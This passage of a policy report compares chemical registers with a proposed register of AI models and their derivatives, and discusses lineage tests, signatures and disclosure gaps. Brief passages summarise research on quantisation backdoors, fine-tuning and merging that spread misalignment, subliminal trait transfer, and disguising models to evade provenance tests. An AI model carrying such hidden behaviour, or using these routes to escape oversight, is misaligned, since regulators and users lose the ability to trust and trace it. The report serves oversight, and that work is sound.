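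ECHA's *Guidance for monomers and polymers* (2023) gives two reasons for exempting polymers from registration. There may be an extremely large number of them on the market, and their molecules are generally of low concern because they are so big. Monomers are generally more hazardous. The EU can still restrict a polymer. In 2023 it restricted microplastics that companies deliberately add to products such as cosmetics, although it had no register of polymers.

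The Rethink Plastic alliance, a coalition of environmental groups, objects in *Why should "No Data, No Market" apply to polymers?* (2021) that the exemption leaves the public without systematic information on which polymers companies sell in Europe, in what quantities, for what uses and with what hazards. Data on the monomers can't supply this information, because companies can make very different plastics from the same monomers.

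Cefic, the European chemical industry's main lobby group, replies in *Avoid additional requirements for polymers* (2025) that companies already have to assess polymers' hazards under EU labelling law and share the results in safety data sheets. Its *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) estimates that registering just the smaller polymers would cost more than €30 billion, about 90% of it for producing data. That estimate assumes companies would have to supply much the same data as for other substances, so simpler registration would cost less. *Upcoming REACH Polymer Regulations*, from Charles River, a company that sells chemical testing, estimates that about 200,000 polymers are on the EU market, of which up to 30,000 might need registration.

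REACH allows the European Commission to propose registering some polymers once it has a practicable and cost-efficient way to choose them. In a 2020 commentary summarised by the Food Packaging Forum, the journalist Andrew Turley blamed the delay in doing so on the size of the task and this non-binding wording. The plan to register polymers was part of the REACH revision that the Commission abandoned in April 2026, and according to National Law Review it is no longer being considered. Industry groups welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* also reports a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Commission members had met industry 93 times and civil society only 14 times.

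In the United States, by contrast, the TSCA Inventory includes polymers, and a new one normally needs a premanufacture notice. EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* describes an exemption for many low-risk polymers, but polymers that break down or are made from unlisted monomers don't qualify.

Registering base models but not their derivatives would copy the European rule. The first reason for that rule also applies to AI, since there are too many derivatives to register them all. The second reason, that linking monomers together usually makes them less hazardous, doesn't apply, because fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than its base, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. The American exemption is a better pattern. Under an AI version, a derivative would be exempt from registration only if all its parents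 were registered and the modification was of a kind known to be low-risk.

### Systems that route between models

Some products send each question to one of several models, such as a small, cheap model for easy questions and a large one for hard questions. This is the closest thing in AI to a mixture. Each model keeps its own weights, and the provider knows which models it uses, so officials could check each of them against the register. Under a rule like the American one for mixtures, the product would not need its own entry as long as every model in it was registered.

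Unlike a tin of paint, though, a routing system can change after the customer has bought it, because the provider can replace a model or change the share of questions each one receives. One solution, based on the formula identifier, would be for the provider to declare its models and an approximate range for the traffic each handles, and to file again if it added a model or went outside a declared range. That would still miss problems caused by the routing itself, such as when a system sends questions refused by one model to a more permissive one.

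### Quantised models

Quantising Heron changes almost every number in the file but leaves most of Heron's abilities intact. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks its 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. The quantised model is more like a less pure version of the same solvent, not a mixture or a polymer. REACH would normally cover both versions of a solvent with the same registration, so the quantised model could reasonably share Heron's entry.

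Officials who test only a model's full-precision version could miss harmful behaviour that someone has designed to appear when the model is quantised. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user quantised them, for example by writing insecure code. If a model and its quantised versions share a registry entry, the entry should state which versions the developer has tested.

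### Adapters

The pirate adapter does nothing without Heron. When a player loads the two together, the result has nearly all of Heron's abilities. An adapter for a model of this size might contain 200 million weights, about 0.3% as many as Heron. The combination looks like a mixture, because Heron's weights don't change and the player can remove the adapter. As with mixtures, a few components can also form many combinations. Ten adapters that work together can form 1,023, each built on Heron.

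The EPA's rules for surface treatments are a closer match. If a company treats silica so that it repels water, the EPA doesn't require a separate entry for the treated silica. But if the company coats glass with a compound that lets the glass react with a plastic, the coated glass is a reportable substance, regardless of the amount of coating. By the same logic, the pirate adapter would not need an entry, but an adapter that stopped Heron from refusing dangerous requests would need one, however small the file.

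The EPA's test depends on what the company intends the coating to do, and a chemist can usually tell what it will do. An adapter's effects are harder to foresee. Someone training an adapter on careless medical advice might expect only worse medical advice, but in Turner and colleagues' experiments, models with such adapters also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

### A merge with three parents

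The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. This normally works only if the models have the same structure and started from the same base model, so the hobbyist's second parent model was probably another firm's fine-tuned version of Heron.

Suppose the hobbyist now merges three fine-tuned versions of Heron. Half of the merge comes from a registered medical model and 30% from a registered legal model. The remaining 20% comes from Nightjar, which an anonymous user uploaded and never registered. If one particular weight is 0.40 in the medical model, 0.60 in the legal model and −0.10 in Nightjar, its value in the merge is:

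0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.36

The hobbyist's software repeats this for all 70 billion weights. Nobody can recover the three original numbers from 0.36 alone.

What the hobbyist has to do depends on which rule the register borrows.

| Rule | Result for the merge |
|---|---|
| Register base models only | Nothing to file, because Heron is registered |
| American rule for mixtures | No entry for the merge, but somebody must register Nightjar |
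| European rule for polymers | The hobbyist must register Nightjar, since its share is above 2% and nobody else has registered it |
| American rule for new substances | The merge needs its own entry |

The first rule takes no account of Nightjar. The polymer rule puts the duty on the hobbyist, who can be found but probably can't carry it out. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it. The same is true of merging. The hobbyist has Nightjar's weights but knows nothing about its training data.

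The poison-centre rules suggest a solution to this. The hobbyist could give the register codes of the two registered parents and, for Nightjar, its name, origin and 20% share. Officials would still know little about Nightjar, but if it turned out to be dangerous, they could tell which merges contained it. They might also want a minimum number of downloads or users, as REACH has a minimum tonnage, so that private experiments didn't fill the register.

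A merge is more like a polymer than a mixture, because its parents no longer exist separately inside it. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate its hazards from theirs. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods can pass on one parent's poor safety training along with its skills. Nightjar's 20% share of the weights therefore doesn't measure how much of its behaviour the merge has inherited.

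### Distillation

The start-up's distilled model contains nothing from Heron's file, so it is neither a mixture nor a polymer of Heron. By training on Heron's answers, it learns some of Heron's skills, style and mistakes, but not necessarily its safeguards. If the start-up asks only harmless questions, or deletes the refusals before training, its model has few refusals to learn from.

A distilled model can derive from more than one earlier model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own much larger model, R1. Their weights come from Qwen or Llama, but much of their reasoning skill comes from R1. A register that recorded only the source of the weights would omit R1, the reason people wanted these models.

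The student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Misaligned behaviour was passed on in the same way, even after they filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It is therefore less of a concern for a start-up that trains its own small model from scratch than for one that begins with Heron's published weights.

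It is also hard to say how much distillation should count. Suppose the start-up collects 200,000 answers of 500 tokens each from Heron, or 100 million tokens, and trains its model on a trillion tokens in total. Heron's answers would make up 0.01% of the training data. Under a 2% test like the one for monomers, Heron wouldn't count as a parent, even though its answers might account for most of the product's usefulness. With a lower cutoff, models that nobody set out to distil would also count as parents, because developers train on the web, which now contains a great deal of AI-written text.

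The start-up's model is best compared to a new substance that resembles an old one. Under REACH, a company can sometimes use test results for one substance as evidence about a chemically similar one, a practice called "read-across", if it can justify the similarity. The start-up's model would likewise have its own entry, and officials could use Heron's test results to decide what to look for, but not to settle whether the model was safe. If Heron could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would have good reason to test its student for the same ability.

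This comparison has two weaknesses. A chemist can compare the structures of two substances directly, but comparing the weights of Heron and its student would show little if the start-up had trained its model from scratch. Many distilled models would also fall below a high compute threshold, so they would not be registered. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula in the EU guidelines, it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the main threshold in McKernon and colleagues' proposal.

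### Recording a model's teacher

Officials could ask the developer of a distilled model to name its teacher in the register. If most of the student's ability came from distillation, officials could learn a lot about the student from the teacher's entry, but if distillation was only one source among several, they would have to rely more on testing the student itself. Knowing the teacher would also help them trace a problem further. DeepSeek published the weights of its small distilled models, so anything those models learned from R1 can pass into fine-tuned versions and merges anywhere.

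Developers might not list a model's parents honestly. Distillation is common, but some developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Listing Heron as a parent is a routine disclosure for the medical company, but a company that distilled a competitor's model without permission would be admitting that it broke a contract by listing that model. A register could make honesty less risky by keeping the answer confidential and barring its use in commercial lawsuits. The competitor would probably object, since the register would hold evidence that the competitor could not use.

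## Can anyone tell which base model a derivative came from?

Researchers who have the weights of both models can usually tell whether one came from the other. Comparing the weights can show, with very little doubt, that two language models share an ancestor. Researchers who can only prompt a model and read its answers make more mistakes, because unrelated models often give the same answers. Most records of lineage rely on what uploaders choose to declare, and about 70% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent.

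### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face's base-model field is one of the labelled fields at the top of a model's card, which is a text file. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site shows the base models on the new model's page, and visitors can look up every model that names Heron as its base. If the site infers the wrong relationship between the two models, the uploader can correct it.

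Uploaders don't have to fill in the base_model field, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says they can publish a model without a card at all. Hugging Face staff sometimes fill gaps by hand, but that won't work for a million models. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, staff member davanstrien proposed the missing entry for one model so that it would appear in its family tree, and the uploader accepted.

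*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on the site, or 29.6%, had a named base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also put the share below 30%. A model trained from scratch has no base to name, so an empty field isn't always an omission. But nobody can tell from an empty field which of the other 1.35 million models were trained from scratch.

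Some uploaders leave the base-model field empty but mention the parent in the card's text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often the text alone was enough to identify the base. The test set contained 2,055 derivatives, nearly all of them fine-tuned models, with the base-model field removed. A simple program that picked out model names from the text found the correct base for 54.3% of them. An official who read every card would therefore still miss many parents, even among models whose base somebody had recorded.

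Documentation often omits how a derivative was made, too. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no stated licence and more than half had no stated method, such as fine-tuning or merging. Many poorly documented models are probably abandoned experiments. In the wider collection the researchers sampled from, models without a task label averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for the others. But the researchers also found widely downloaded models with neither a stated licence nor a stated method.

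It is much less clear how often a completed field names the wrong parent. Checking would require independent evidence of where the model came from, which the card's text can't provide because the person who filled in the field also wrote the text.

### What the family trees show

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* built its family trees from these declarations, so the trees leave out any relationship that nobody declared. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, but the tree is five generations deep. The deepest trees on the site have nearly 40 generations.

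Long chains break easily because each uploader usually names only the immediate parent. If every uploader in a chain of ten steps had a 90% chance of naming the parent, the chain would be complete only about 35% of the time. One gap near the top also cuts off every model below it from the base model.

The trees also group models differently than a register would. A developer that releases small and large versions of a model usually gives each its own page with no parent, so they count as separate families. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, the developer could register both under one entry.

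Developers who name the parent model don't always pass on its conditions. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% had different licences, and the change was usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, obliges anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms, including limits on use. Gemma derivatives that carry a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* concludes that such changes often breach the original terms. If a register attached safety conditions to Heron, some downstream developers would probably drop those too, whether or not they named Heron.

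### What a signature proves

A digital signature can protect a model's files and any statement that comes with them. It works in roughly these steps:

1. Heron's developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. If a single weight changes, the code changes completely.
2. The developer signs the list of codes with a private key that nobody else has.
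3. A hospital that downloads Heron calculates the codes again and uses the developer's public key to check them against the signed list.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released software for signing models in this way in 2025.

If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that it has exactly the files the keyholder signed. The check doesn't show whether Heron is safe or whether its documentation is accurate. It also doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, because anyone can download an unsigned model and sign it with their own key.

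A base model's signature doesn't carry over to its derivatives. When the medical company fine-tunes Heron, it creates a new file with a new hash, so Heron's signature no longer matches. Quantising or merging the model has the same effect. Signatures are meant to detect changes, so the check should fail, but the failure doesn't show whether the file is a slightly altered copy of Heron or an unrelated model. The pirate adapter doesn't change Heron's files, so a player can still verify those, but Heron's signature doesn't cover the adapter.

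The medical company can sign its new files and add a signed statement that they came from Heron, including Heron's hash. Officials would then know who made the claim and which version of Heron it referred to, but not whether it was true.

A claim about which base model a derivative came from would be stronger if someone else had witnessed the training. If the company fine-tuned Heron through the developer's API, the developer would run the training on its own computers and could sign a record identifying both the base model and the derivative. Nobody can do this for the hobbyist, who works alone on a downloaded copy.

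### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials would put such statements into a standard format that software can read. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where tools such as npm install the components a program needs using a file that lists them by name and version. Two widely used formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's design, its training data and the models it came from.

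Ajibode and colleagues point out that these formats depend on information that model repositories don't reliably contain. Programmers get much of their list automatically, but people who upload models usually have to write theirs themselves. Training data is missing even more often than parentage. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare a dataset.

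Software could infer some of the missing information. Most language models come with a configuration file, which specifies how many layers the model has and how to load it. People who modify models tend to add or remove settings in predictable ways. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to recognise these patterns, along with the labels on the model's page. It predicted a model's type correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time. Predicting the missing methods increased the number of chains they could describe from 31,795 to 131,788.

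The program infers how somebody made a derivative but doesn't establish which base model it came from. The configuration file can sometimes help with that too. For example, the file for one small chatbot still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT, presumably because the developer started from it. Such traces are useful leads, but they are plain text that anyone can edit. A bill of materials should mark any predicted entry as a prediction.

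### Comparing the weights

The models themselves can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for two models whose weights are both available. A developer fills a new model with random weights before training it. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from separate sets of random weights.

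In its simplest form, the test has five steps:

1. Take the same layer from each model. Each layer contains thousands of units, numbered in order, and each unit has its own weights.
2. Pair every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall.
3. Check whether the paired units have the same numbers. Unit 500 in Heron has no reason to resemble unit 500 in an unrelated model, but it should resemble unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy, which began as an exact duplicate.
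4. Calculate a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much agreement in the numbering if the models were unrelated.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Step 3 uses a standard measure of whether two lists are in the same order:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In a toy layer with n = 5 units, if units 1 to 5 in Heron match units 1 to 5 in the medical company's model, all the differences are zero and the correlation is 1. If Heron's units instead match units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 of some other model, in that order, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, totaling 22. The correlation is then 1 − 132/120, or −0.1, about what we would expect from chance. Five units are too few to be strong evidence, but with thousands of units in each layer, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

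Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. Comparisons of Llama 2 with its own derivatives gave p-values too small for the computer to store, below about 10^-307. Comparisons with unrelated models gave unremarkable values such as 0.25 and 0.60.

The test also worked after a great deal of further training. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens in two rounds, equal to 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. If we count the two rounds together, that exceeds one third of the original compute, the threshold at which the European Commission would normally treat a modified model as new. A regulator could therefore still identify models derived from Heron after the law had begun treating them as new models.

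Two unrelated models might also look related because their developers used the same methods and data. To check this, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same design but different starting weights. The test did not identify them as related.

The simple form requires two models with the same design, and a developer who alters a model to disguise it can make the test miss the relationship. Zhu and colleagues built a second form for these cases. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its scores across the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. It still detected a derivative of Llama 2 after they retrained any one of its 32 main blocks from scratch. It could also show which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one. The researchers couldn't try every disguise, so a determined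 developer might still evade the test.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which is the parent or whether both descend from a third. If the hobbyist's merge matched Heron, officials would know that it belonged to Heron's family but not that Nightjar was one of its parents. The test also couldn't connect the start-up's distilled model to Heron if the start-up had trained the distilled model from scratch.

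### Comparing the answers

Officials often won't have a suspect model's weights, because the company offers it only through an API. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers are enough. They reasoned that a derivative should agree with its parent more often than with other models. To test whether the medical company's model came from Heron, an investigator would:

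1. Choose several control models that have similar abilities to Heron but can't be ancestors of the suspect.
2. Write a large number of short, random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
3. Give every prompt to the suspect, Heron and the controls, and record the first token of each answer.
4. Count how often the suspect agrees with Heron and how often it agrees with each control.
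5. Test whether its agreement with Heron is higher than its agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model agrees with Heron no more often than with a control model. The investigator needs to reject it for every control, and the method adjusts the significance threshold because each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke.

Suppose the suspect agrees with Heron on 420 prompts out of 1,000 and with the closest control on 300. The standard error of the difference is about 0.021, so the gap of 0.12 is 5.6 standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce. If the suspect had agreed with Heron on only 320, the gap would be about one standard error, and the investigator could neither conclude that the suspect came from Heron nor rule it out.

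Nikolić and colleagues collected more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, their method found between 80% and 90% of the true relationships. When it named a parent, it was right between 90% and 95% of the time. They got similar accuracy with about 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models tended to disagree. Heron, with 70 billion parameters, is much larger than any model in this experiment.

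Testing with more prompts makes it easier to detect weak similarities, so it finds more real derivatives but also more models that are alike for other reasons. For example, two companies' models may give similar answers because both were separately trained on medical texts.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random, the method's accuracy in naming parents fell to 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and to below 10% in a more varied one. A company accused of copying Heron for a medical product should therefore ask whether the controls included other medical models.

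Heavy modification weakens the evidence because it makes the derivative's answers less like its parent's. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. The same assumption underlies *Stemma* (2026), a newer method. *Stemma* needs only text from the suspected derivative, but it needs next-token probabilities from the suspected parent. A regulator could get these for Heron if its developer had to provide them.

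### Telling a parent from a grandparent

Officials may want to know which generation introduced a fault as well as which family a model belongs to. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives closer relatives higher scores. The method requires the weights of both models, the parent's initial random weights, and test inputs based on the parent's training data.

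The method subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the parent's starting weights. This produces a third model that represents what changed during fine-tuning. If the child came from the parent, a combination of the child's responses and the third model's should resemble the parent's. A small neural network, trained on known families, combines the two sets of responses and scores the match, with a maximum of 1.

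The researchers built families of image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories, and compared each child with its ancestors.

| Relationship | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent and great-grandchild | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0–0.20 |

The suggested thresholds for these classifiers are about 0.3 for membership of the same family and 0.7 for a direct parent. Scores varied with the type of model, so officials would need to set new thresholds for each type. Scores also fall with every generation. Four generations were easy to tell apart, but a method that relies on this decline would probably work poorly on the deepest family trees on Hugging Face.

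Shang and colleagues also considered that someone might falsely present a model as the parent of a successful product to gain credit or money. In their design, a trusted authority holds the original evidence and rejects a claimed parent whose score is too low. A register would need similar protection if developers could earn fees or gain control by claiming other people's models as descendants.

### Testing two million models

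A test that works well on one suspected model can produce many false accusations when officials run it on an entire model hub. Suppose a hub has 2 million models, and 1% of them, or 20,000, are undeclared descendants of a registered model. A test that detects 95% of these descendants would flag 19,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 1,980,000 models, that would add 19,800, and about half of the 38,800 flagged models would be false accusations.

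The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common undeclared descendants are, which nobody knows. Each row below assumes that the test still detects 95% of them.

| Undeclared descendants | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 19,000 | 19,800 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 1,980 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,900 | 19,980 | 91% |
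| 10% | 1% | 190,000 | 18,000 | 9% |

We can't apply Nikolić and colleagues' accuracy of 90% to 95% directly to a whole hub, because derivatives were a large part of their collections, including 383 of the 531 models in one. If the proportion of derivatives were much smaller, more of the same test's flags would be wrong. They had better results when they started with a particular suspected parent, with nearly all the positive findings correct. Their method is therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching a hub for suspects.

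Checking every model against every entry in a register would produce even more false matches. With 50 registered base models, there would be 100 million comparisons, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about a million. Nikolić and colleagues partly avoid this by finding the closest candidate first and testing only that one.

For open-weight models, comparing weights works much better. Related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had such small p-values that officials could require a p-value below one in a billion and still identify them. At that threshold, 100 million comparisons of unrelated models would produce 0.1 false matches on average. Officials could use configuration files to skip pairs with different designs, which the simple form of the test can't compare.

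The p-values in the simple form are also valid however the suspect was trained, as long as Heron's developer used ordinary training methods. A dishonest developer might hide a derivative's relationship to Heron, but the test would very rarely flag an unrelated model by chance.

Officials could also run a second test on everything flagged by the first. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, a second test with the same error rates would reduce the 19,800 false flags to 198 and keep 18,050 of the correct ones. But two tests based on models' answers would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as confusing two medical models. A second test that compared weights instead would be more useful.

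### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute in China shows how hard it is to settle where a model came from without agreed rules. Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The paper claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

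The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between statistics from part of each model's weights. The author also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the business publication TMTPost. The anonymous author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

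Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day. It said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips and had not continued training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards. A former employee also alleged that Huawei had reused parts of Qwen, according to a summary of Chinese press coverage in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

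None of this evidence is conclusive. The correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often independently trained models score as high on the same measure. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which a company can do without copying any weights. Huawei's denial and the former employee's allegation both came from interested parties. An independent laboratory could have compared the published weights using a method with known error rates, but there was no register through which either side could request this.

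### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its programming software, without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), Kimi's own employees made the discovery.

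Cursor had permission to use the model. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. According to Dataconomy, one of Cursor's founders called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi in the launch announcement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Kimi K2.5 is also the base for the next version.

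Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training, which is about nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Under the EU guidelines, Cursor would very probably count as the provider of a new model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. That would settle who is responsible for the model, but officials would still want to know which base model it came from. If someone discovered hidden behaviour in Kimi K2.5, officials would need to check whether it had survived Cursor's training.

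Names that developers had left behind helped start both cases. Such clues can quickly lead investigators to a model's origin, but a more careful developer might not leave any.

### What a working system needs

A register would need an identifier for each exact version of a model. Names are not enough, because people rename models and one name can cover several versions. A hash of the weight files would identify a version wherever it appeared, and the register could link it to a permanent entry number. A derivative's entry would then list the entry numbers of the models it was built from. Companies can similarly use an ingredient's code when they file a mixture with European poison centres.

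Officials would also need a reference to compare a suspected derivative with. For open-weight models, the register could keep a copy of the weights in case the developer deleted them. This is harder for closed models. Under the 2023 registry proposal, developers would keep their own weights, and a central store of every company's most valuable models would be an obvious target for thieves. A developer could instead deposit a fingerprint, such as its model's answers and token probabilities for a secret set of prompts. This would allow some tests based on answers, but not a full comparison of weights. In a serious dispute, an independent laboratory could compare the weights on the developer's premises.

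The developer should prepare this material when it registers the model. Shang and colleagues' method needs the parent's starting weights, which a company might not otherwise keep. The register would also need new fingerprints as testing methods improved.

The standard of proof should depend on what officials intend to do. A name in a configuration file, or answers that closely match a base model's, could justify asking a developer where its model came from. Before removing a product that hospitals rely on, officials should normally have stronger evidence, either an admission, reliable training records or a comparison of weights with a very low false-alarm rate. They should also publish the method's error rates for models of similar size and purpose, and state which controls they used. If a company refused to provide its weights, officials would need a legal power to demand them, which Shang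 and colleagues assume a court would supply.

Finally, a developer needs a way to appeal. It should be able to see the evidence, suggest better controls and have a second laboratory repeat the test. A company that trained its model from scratch could produce copies saved during training and records of the computing time it used. A hobbyist might have kept nothing, so the burden of proof should stay with the officials. Base model developers should also be able to appeal when someone wrongly lists their model as a parent, because otherwise they could be blamed for an unrelated model.

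## Do registers collect the information that regulators need?

Tracing a faulty model back to Heron helps officials only if Heron's register entry contains useful information. Chemical registers have often lacked the information that would be most useful. For decades, most American notices about new chemicals came without any test results. The EU made safety data compulsory, but German reviewers found that between a quarter and a third of the required items did not meet the requirements. Public documentation of AI models tends to be even vaguer. Even a thorough safety test of Heron may also be a poor guide to the safety of a fine-tuned copy, a problem that solvents mostly don't have.

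### Missing tests under TSCA

Companies don't have to run tests before they file a premanufacture notice. When GAO auditors examined the system in 2005, the EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. Companies had little reason to produce more, since some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take over a year.

The EPA could issue a rule requiring tests, but it first had to find that:

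1. the existing data were insufficient to judge the chemical's effects;
2. testing was necessary to fill the gap;
3. the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or companies would make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it.

For a chemical made in modest quantities, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could demand more. EDF, an American environmental group, called this a "Catch-22". For widely used chemicals, the EPA could instead point to volume and exposure, but officials told GAO that a testing rule took between two and ten years to finish.

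Companies also had a reason not to test their chemicals for problems. They had to tell the EPA if they found evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report.

When the EPA had no test results for a new chemical, it estimated the chemical's toxicity from known chemicals with a similar structure. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the EPA's methods predicted very accurately how toxic certain polymers were to rainbow trout, but their predictions for algae growth were wrong about a quarter of the time. EPA officials said their methods erred on the side of caution and worked well for choosing which chemicals to examine closely. Only about 20% of notices went on to a full review.

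Since the 2016 reform, the EPA has counted missing data against the company, which has led to long delays. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency typically decided within the 90-day review period less than 10% of the time.

The 2024 registry proposal for AI models resembles the older American system in that a developer that had run no tests would leave the section on testing blank. The proposal's lower threshold also covers a model trained on general data only if someone has shown that the model has dangerous abilities, so a developer could stay off the register by not testing for them.

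AI regulators can get test results faster than the EPA could in 2005. With access to a model, they can put thousands of questions to it in a day rather than wait a year for an animal study. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Chinese officials already require test accounts for the services they review. A regulator with enough skilled staff could therefore collect some of the missing information itself.

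### Confidential chemicals

According to GAO, about 95% of premanufacture notices contained something the company claimed as confidential, sometimes including the identity of the chemical. The EPA could reject unjustified claims, but it lacked the staff to examine many of them. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those, which shows that some companies kept information secret until the EPA objected. Most claims may still have been justified, because the EPA had picked ones that looked weak.

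EPA staff could read the confidential parts, but state agencies and foreign governments generally couldn't. In a trial in Illinois, state regulators found the toxicity data useful for planning emergency responses to factory accidents. They also identified companies that had sent information to the EPA but apparently hadn't sent it to the state, although the law required them to.

Since Congress tightened the rules in 2016, the EPA has had to review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of most other claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 final decisions by April 2025. The agency rejected 3,042 claims outright and 1,168 in part, together about 39% of the total. In May 2024 it published the previously secret identities of 1,109 chemicals, according to EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the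 TSCA Inventory*.

Many confidentiality claims now also expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. A law firm's notice, *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), describes the first 294, which were due to expire between June and August 2026.

The problem extends beyond the United States. In 2020 the chemist Zhanyun Wang and colleagues compared 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions and counted more than 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures, up to three times as many as earlier estimates. The public could not identify many of them, because companies had claimed more than 50,000 identities as confidential and up to 70,000 entries had ambiguous descriptions. An entry such as "reaction product of fatty acids" may be enough to register a chemical, but a scientist who finds an unknown chemical in a river can't match it to that description.

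A register of models might have similar problems. Under the 2024 proposal, the public could find out whether Heron was registered but could not read its test results. Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, such as a test that explains how to get a model to help with a weapon. But the hospital considering the medical company's product would learn very little from the register, and a medical regulator might learn no more unless the law made it an approved reader.

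### REACH dossiers

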